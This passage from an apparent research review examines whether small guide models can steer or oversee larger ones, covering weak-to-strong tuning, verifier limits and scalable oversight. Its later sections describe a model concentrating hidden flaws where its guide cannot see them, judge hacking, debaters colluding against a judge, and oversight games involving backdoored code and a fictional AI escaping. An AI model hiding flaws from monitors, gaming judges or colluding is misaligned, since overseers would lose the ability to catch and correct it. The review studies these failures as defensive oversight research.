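The pair was far weaker than the model it improved. A 0.5B pair also raised the 7B model to 45.0% on Arena-Hard, although DPO hadn't improved the 0.5B model's own answers. Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the effect grows in the larger model. Part of the reason may be that values of γ below 1, which gave better results in their dialogue experiment, amplify the small model's change, much as weight extrapolation does. DPO on the 7B model had no such amplification, so the comparison may partly reflect how strongly each method changed the model.

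*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* failed to reproduce the gain. Its version of WSPO lowered the average score of a 7B Qwen2.5 model from 35.2% to 25.6% and of an 8B Llama 3 model from 26.5% to 18.1%. The two studies used different large models and different pairs, and the method may be sensitive to γ, but the results differ so much that the original one is hard to rely on.

That paper's own method, ConG, has the small pair write the training data. To choose each token, the program scores it with

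log P_S+ − w log P_S

after discarding tokens that the tuned small model considers far less likely than its top choice. With w = 0, this is ordinary sampling from the tuned model, and with w = 1 it uses only the log-ratio. In the three-token example from the section on logit addition, w = 0.5 raises B's probability from 0.42 to 0.58. Values of w between about 0.5 and 0.7 worked best. The large model first trains on the resulting answers. It then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DPO trains it to prefer the small pair's answers to its own.

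The table gives the average of four win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The guides were 3B models from the same families.

| Training of the large model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Answers from the small model before DPO | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Answers from the small model after DPO | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| WeakTeacher, an earlier weak-to-strong method | 43.5 | 32.6 |
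| Answers from the contrast between the two | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Answers from the contrast, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The DPO stage assumes that the small pair's answers are better than the large model's. That was plausible here, because the small models scored 37.8% and 31.3% after DPO, above the large models they were then used to train. If the large model already wrote better answers than the pair, the same step could train it toward worse answers.

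Gains were larger when the guide and the student were closer in capability. Training a 7B model on answers from a 7B pair helped more than training it on answers from a 1.5B pair. But the 7B pair is also a better guide, so the experiment can't show whether the smaller gap or the better guide matters. The main results are mixed. With Qwen, a 3B model used as its own guide gained more on average than the larger student it guided (22 points versus 17), but with Llama it gained less (13 versus 15). The pattern is still discouraging for using this method with a guide much weaker than the student.

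### Does the signal lie in the change or in the small model itself?

Feng and colleagues' comparison suggests that the student benefits from the change reinforcement learning made to the small model, since imitating that same model made the student worse. Results from their two teacher pairs also support this. The pair in the table above raised Qwen3-1.7B by 10.0 points on AIME 2024. A second pair with much higher scores, 61.8% before reinforcement learning and 72.5% after, raised it by only slightly more, 10.7 points. Students from a different model family also improved without coming to share most of the teacher's likely next tokens, so they weren't simply copying it.

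However, moving from imitation to the log-ratio both subtracts the small model's earlier preferences and keeps the student close to the original large model. Either change could prevent the damage. The distinction matters because Yuan and colleagues found that the subtraction made little difference when they ranked mathematics solutions.

ConG tests this more cleanly by training its large models in the same way on answers from the tuned small model and on answers from the contrast. Training on the contrast's answers gave results that were 12.1 points better for Qwen and 9.5 points better for Llama. Discarding unlikely tokens may explain some of this gain, but the small models' answers also got worse when w fell below 0.5, which suggests that the subtraction itself helped.

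Yu and colleagues examined the 1% of tokens that the log-ratio favours most in 200 mathematics solutions, meaning those whose log-probability rose most after reinforcement learning. About 16% of these tokens were in planning passages, compared with 9% of all tokens, and 24% were in passages that carried out the steps, compared with 41% of all tokens. A small model may therefore be able to pass on a better way of organising a solution even when it makes more mistakes in the calculations.

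These results don't show how much the training adds to the guidance. Yu and colleagues compare their student with the small models and with imitation, but not with answers generated by the combined teacher, a frozen 8B model with a logit offset, as in proxy-tuning. If the teacher scored as well as the student, training would have removed the need to run the small models at inference time without improving the answers. If the student did better, it would have generalised beyond the guidance, as the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments did beyond their labels.

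## Does steering by small models help people oversee AI more capable than they are?

Small models could help people oversee more capable AI if they can extend human judgement to work that people can't assess themselves. People would judge a small model's answers, tune the model on those judgements, and then use it to guide a larger model whose answers are too hard for people to judge. The general problem is called scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as how to supervise AI systems reliably when they may be more capable than their evaluators.

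The plan works only if all of the following are true:

1. People can judge the small model's answers well enough to tune it.
2. What the small model learns from them also applies to answers that they can't judge.
3. The large model can produce good answers, and the guide has enough influence to bring them out.
4. The large model's errors aren't concentrated where the guide fails to notice them.

If people could judge the large model's answers, they could tune that model directly or check its work themselves. A small model that reproduces their judgements would still save them time, since it could score thousands of answers a minute. That would let them oversee more work, but not work that is too hard for them to judge. For that, the small model has to apply their judgement correctly to answers they can't assess themselves.

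### The case for a small guide

People can test a guide separately on questions with known answers, and replace it or turn it off if it fails.

A frozen large model also can't learn to exploit the guide's scores, because it never trains on them. In reinforcement learning against a judge model, the trained model can learn to write answers that the judge accepts more often without being right more often. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports this pattern and attributes it to judges scoring how plausible an answer looks. Even with a frozen model, using the guide to choose the best of many answers can still favour ones that merely look good.

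Judging can also take less skill than producing, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues use factorisation as an example. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but the answer 83 × 97 is easy to check. Revising a draft, as Aligner does, may also be easier than writing one.

Some weak guides have improved stronger models. The best examples so far are the two 7B pairs that raised the win rates of better chat models, and the 1.5B pair whose log-ratio improved a 4B and a 7B model when used in training.

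Zhou and colleagues claim that their search is a case of weak-to-strong generalization when the guide is weaker than the large model, and they call for research on how it might fail. Ji and colleagues make a stronger claim about Aligner. They propose combining weak and strong models to provide "reliable and scalable supervision", because people find it increasingly hard to give reliable feedback as AI takes on tasks they can't follow. Both groups report experiments on benchmarks but leave open whether any developer uses such a scheme to oversee its most capable models.

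### Where did the supervision come from?

None of these experiments tests the whole plan, because the supervision didn't come only from people judging work they could understand. Many of Aligner's training corrections came from GPT-4. In the human evaluation, GPT-4 first judged each pair of answers and gave its reasons, and crowdworkers then checked its verdict. In samples of up to 500 items, the crowdworkers agreed with Ji and colleagues 80% of the time and with the project's quality inspectors 82%. That is reasonable agreement, but people who had already read GPT-4's reasoning were not independent judges.

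Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to judge their instruction-following results. The 1.5B pair in Feng and colleagues' experiment learned from a program that checked its answers to mathematics problems, which is far more reliable than supervision by a person who can't solve them.

The tasks were also easy to assess, since they mostly involved style, preferences, visible harm or problems with known answers. Ji and colleagues point out that safety is easier to assess than helpfulness, and that a model can often become safer by refusing. Their gains in harmlessness are therefore weak evidence that a corrector could recognise a harmful plan that an expert would struggle to understand.

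### Does judgement carry over to harder work?

The evidence on verifiers is discouraging. Zhou, Xu and colleagues grouped problems by how often a varied set of models solved them. They scored each verifier by averaging how often it accepted right answers and how often it rejected wrong ones, so guessing would score 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, the score rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off at about 0.65 even for the better verifiers.

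A small guide is therefore at a clear disadvantage on problems of medium difficulty, but even a much larger judge may do little better on hard ones.

Some kinds of claims are no easier to judge than to produce. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) distinguishes false claims that break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited source from those that take about as much expertise to detect as to avoid. A non-expert can check a multiplication but not whether a proposed drug will damage the liver, and a short explanation from the model that proposed the drug may not help.

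Even a guide with perfect judgement can't select a good answer that the large model never generates. If the large model gives a right answer once in 1,000 attempts, 64 samples will include one only about 6% of the time. Selection also can't remove a hidden flaw that appears in every answer. A corrector or a logit offset could remove it, but only if the small model can identify the better answer.

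### Errors that the guide can't detect

Having a guide check an answer several times helps only if the guide doesn't keep missing the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability, α, of passing a check. The verifier nearly always catches errors with α near 0 and nearly always misses those with α near 1. A wrong answer passes all k checks with probability α^k.

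Suppose a guide accepts 20% of the large model's wrong answers on average, and let α be the chance that it accepts a particular one. If α is 0.2 for every wrong answer, only 0.8% of them pass three checks. If α is instead 1 for 15% of them and about 0.06 for the rest, the average is still 20%, but 15% pass three checks, and the same share would pass a hundred.

The large model's own errors may be particularly hard for the guide to catch. The same paper argues that researchers must test a verifier on errors made by the model it will check, because a verifier that catches random errors very well can still miss that model's typical ones.

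The problem is probably worse when the two models are alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are by how much more often they agree than they would by chance, given their accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated, so only agreement above 82% indicates similarity.

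They then had nine models mark answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model answered 51% correctly, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

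This matters for logit addition, which needs two models with a shared vocabulary. The easiest way to get them is to take both from the same family, but a guide from the large model's family is likely to share more of its mistakes. Methods that exchange plain text let people choose a less similar guide. That choice may help less over time, since Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. However, they compared models of roughly equal accuracy, so the trend may not apply to a small guide and a much stronger model.

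The errors discussed so far have been accidental, but a large model that optimized its answers for the guide's score would put its errors where the guide misses them. Suppose 1% of its answers contain a flaw that the guide can't detect. If the flaw has no effect on the score, best-of-64 still returns a flawed answer 1% of the time. But if the model makes its flawed answers score higher than all the others, it returns one 47% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would barely distinguish the two cases.

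### Ability, behaviour and wrongdoing

Oversight involves at least three different jobs, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

| Job | Example | Evidence from small guides |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting ability | Getting a model to check its reasoning | Moderate gains in mathematics, some science and code |
| Shaping behaviour | Making answers polite, harmless or suitably detailed | The largest and most consistent gains |
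| Detecting wrongdoing | Noticing that a helpful-looking program contains a deliberate flaw | Almost none |

A pair of small models that makes a large base model follow instructions adds a behaviour that people can easily recognise. When an offset makes a 32B model go back over its work, it draws on an ability the model already had. Neither case gives the large model an incentive to hide anything from the guide.

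*ReplayRCA* (2026) comes somewhat closer to detecting wrongdoing. It tests AI supervisors that watch another agent and can intervene at checkpoints, then replays the run to measure how much damage each intervention prevented. Over 87 runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, prevented a net 27.5 points of damage. The leading supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, prevented 29.1, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The DeepSeek model wrote an average of 8,660 tokens at each checkpoint, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which did worse, wrote 1,008. A small supervisor may therefore be able to make up for its size by reasoning for longer.

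That is encouraging for live supervision, but the agents were failing at their tasks, not trying to evade a supervisor. A mistake such as refunding the wrong customer shows up in the records, but a model hiding its actions would try to make those records look normal.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. Each model received an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

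1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so it wins half the time if their ratings are equal and 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which they used as a rough measure of general capability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play it, rise in a straight line, and level off once the model had mastered it.

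The last column below gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the general capability gap is 400 points.

| Game | Overseer's job | Effect of greater capability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating others | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
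| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Attackers improve much faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseers improve, the AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The success rate in debate is far higher than in the other games, but the rates aren't directly comparable, because a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The trend in debate still matters for oversight because it suggests that a better judge helps and that a more capable debater isn't automatically more misleading. The trend was similar on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth, neither side's performance changed much with its capability.

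The code game results are less alarming than they look in the table. More capable attackers won more often because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of less capable models. However, the backdoors in the game were often obvious to people, whereas a real attack could be spread across many files and be harder to notice.

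If one overseer is too weak, people might use a chain of them. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then become the trusted model for the next step. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Suppose the total capability gap is D, the chain has n equal steps, and an overseer has an advantage of a rating points over an equally capable opponent. If game ratings rise point for point with general capability on both sides, their formula becomes

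P(success) = [1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400)]^(−n)

The exponent n appears because every step has to succeed. For a gap of 1,000 points, the formula gives these results.

| Overseer's advantage at equal capability | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 600 | 9.1% | 62% |

A chain can help a great deal, but only if the task favours the overseer. If it doesn't, each step adds another chance to fail. The formula also treats the steps as independent, which would be wrong if a flaw missed at one step made the next overseer worse.

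Small guides are awkward to use in such a chain. Removing the guide restores the original large model, so guidance at inference time doesn't turn that model into a trusted one. The overseer for the next step would have to be the guide and the large model together, so people would need to keep every earlier guide running. Training the large model on the guide's signal would avoid this, but the model could then learn the guide's weaknesses.

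These results come from simplified games in which models acted deceptively because their prompts told them to. It is also unclear whether the gap itself causes oversight to fail. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* considers another explanation, that the judge's own ability matters rather than the gap. The two are hard to separate because a weaker judge usually also means a larger gap. To separate them, the paper compares different judges at similar gaps, but most of its judges are between one and 16 times the size of the model being trained. The only smaller judge solves the test problems about as well as that model does. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the model they judge, which is the case that matters most here.

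### Making the guide stronger

Defenders of small guides can reply that a guide needn't work alone, since it could run a program, look up a source or use a proof checker. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* partly supports this reply. In its model, adding more critics with the same blind spots can't reduce errors below a certain level, while tools, new evidence and independent expertise can. The reply is strongest where good tools already exist. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid but not that a business plan is honest.

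Another possibility is to have two strong models argue in front of a weak one, so that each might expose the other's mistakes. How well this works depends on how often they disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that a judge weaker than its advisers will nearly always accept an answer they agree on. If each of two advisers is wrong on 10% of questions, and on half of those they give the same wrong answer, the judge will accept a wrong answer on about 5% of questions even if it settles every dispute correctly. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

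People could also divide a difficult judgement into easier ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an older proposal called recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models to help people train the next, more capable generation. For a single problem, a guide might check the reasoning one step at a time.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a verifier of this kind, which is given a correct partial argument and checks whether the next step is correct. Suppose a model writes a correct next step 30% of the time, the verifier never makes a mistake, and a solution needs 20 steps. Without the verifier, the model's chance of getting all 20 steps right is less than one in ten billion. With it, the model completes the solution 56% of the time if allowed up to ten attempts per step, and 98% of the time if allowed up to 20. The paper is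 about making weak models accurate, though, and overseeing a strong model adds a difficulty, because steps that each look reasonable may be harmful in combination.

Perhaps the best reply is to train the guide on the strong model's errors. In *Verify to Amplify*, the verifier is trained on reasoning that it and the other model produce together, which is the kind of text it will later have to judge. But someone has to label the errors, and people can't do that reliably on the problems for which they need the guide. They could use problems whose answers become known later, or plant errors. Planted errors are easy to label but may not resemble those the model would make, or hide, by itself. The benefit may also be small, as it was when Zhang and colleagues trained a reasoning guide on a large model's attempts using an answer key.

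### An experiment that would count as evidence

A good experiment would need questions whose answers the experimenters can judge but the overseers can't. Programming is a convenient choice. The overseers could be people with basic programming experience, who can judge short programs but not long ones. The experimenters would check the long programs with thorough hidden tests for security flaws as well as ordinary bugs.

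The overseers would compare pairs of short programs, and the experimenters would tune a small model on those comparisons alone, without labels or examples from a stronger model. The tuned model and its untuned version would then guide a frozen large model on the long programs. The large model would have to solve more of these than either the guide or the overseers could. The experiment would make the following comparisons.

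| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Large model alone | Whether guidance helps at all |
| Large model choosing among the same number of its own answers | Whether the gain comes only from extra attempts |
| Guide tuned on shuffled judgements | Whether the overseers' judgements matter |
| Overseers choosing among the answers themselves | Whether the guide adds to what people can do |
| Large model tuned on the same judgements | Whether training would have worked as well |
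| Guide tuned on hidden-test results for other long programs | How much the limits of human judgement cost |

In a second part, the experimenters would train or instruct the large model to hide flaws in some programs, and show it examples of what the guide accepts and rejects. They would measure how often the guide picks a flawed program when choosing from 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates. If it picks flawed programs more often as the number of candidates grows, the guide is helping the large model hide its flaws.

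The experimenters should also use several guides and several large models. Some pairs should have similar gaps but different guides, which would help separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the guide's own ability. At least one guide should come from a different model family than the large model, to test whether shared mistakes are part of the problem.

A test of 2,000 tasks could show a three-point gain in accuracy fairly clearly. If guidance changed whether the final program was right on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about one percentage point. Studying rare flaws would require a larger sample.

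The plan would have strong support if a guide made better choices on long programs than either the large model or the overseers, kept that advantage as the large model became more capable, and didn't pick candidates with concealed flaws more often as the number of candidates grew. If the guide helped only with unintentional mistakes, it would still be useful for drawing out the large model's abilities, but people couldn't rely on it to oversee a model that might be deceiving them.
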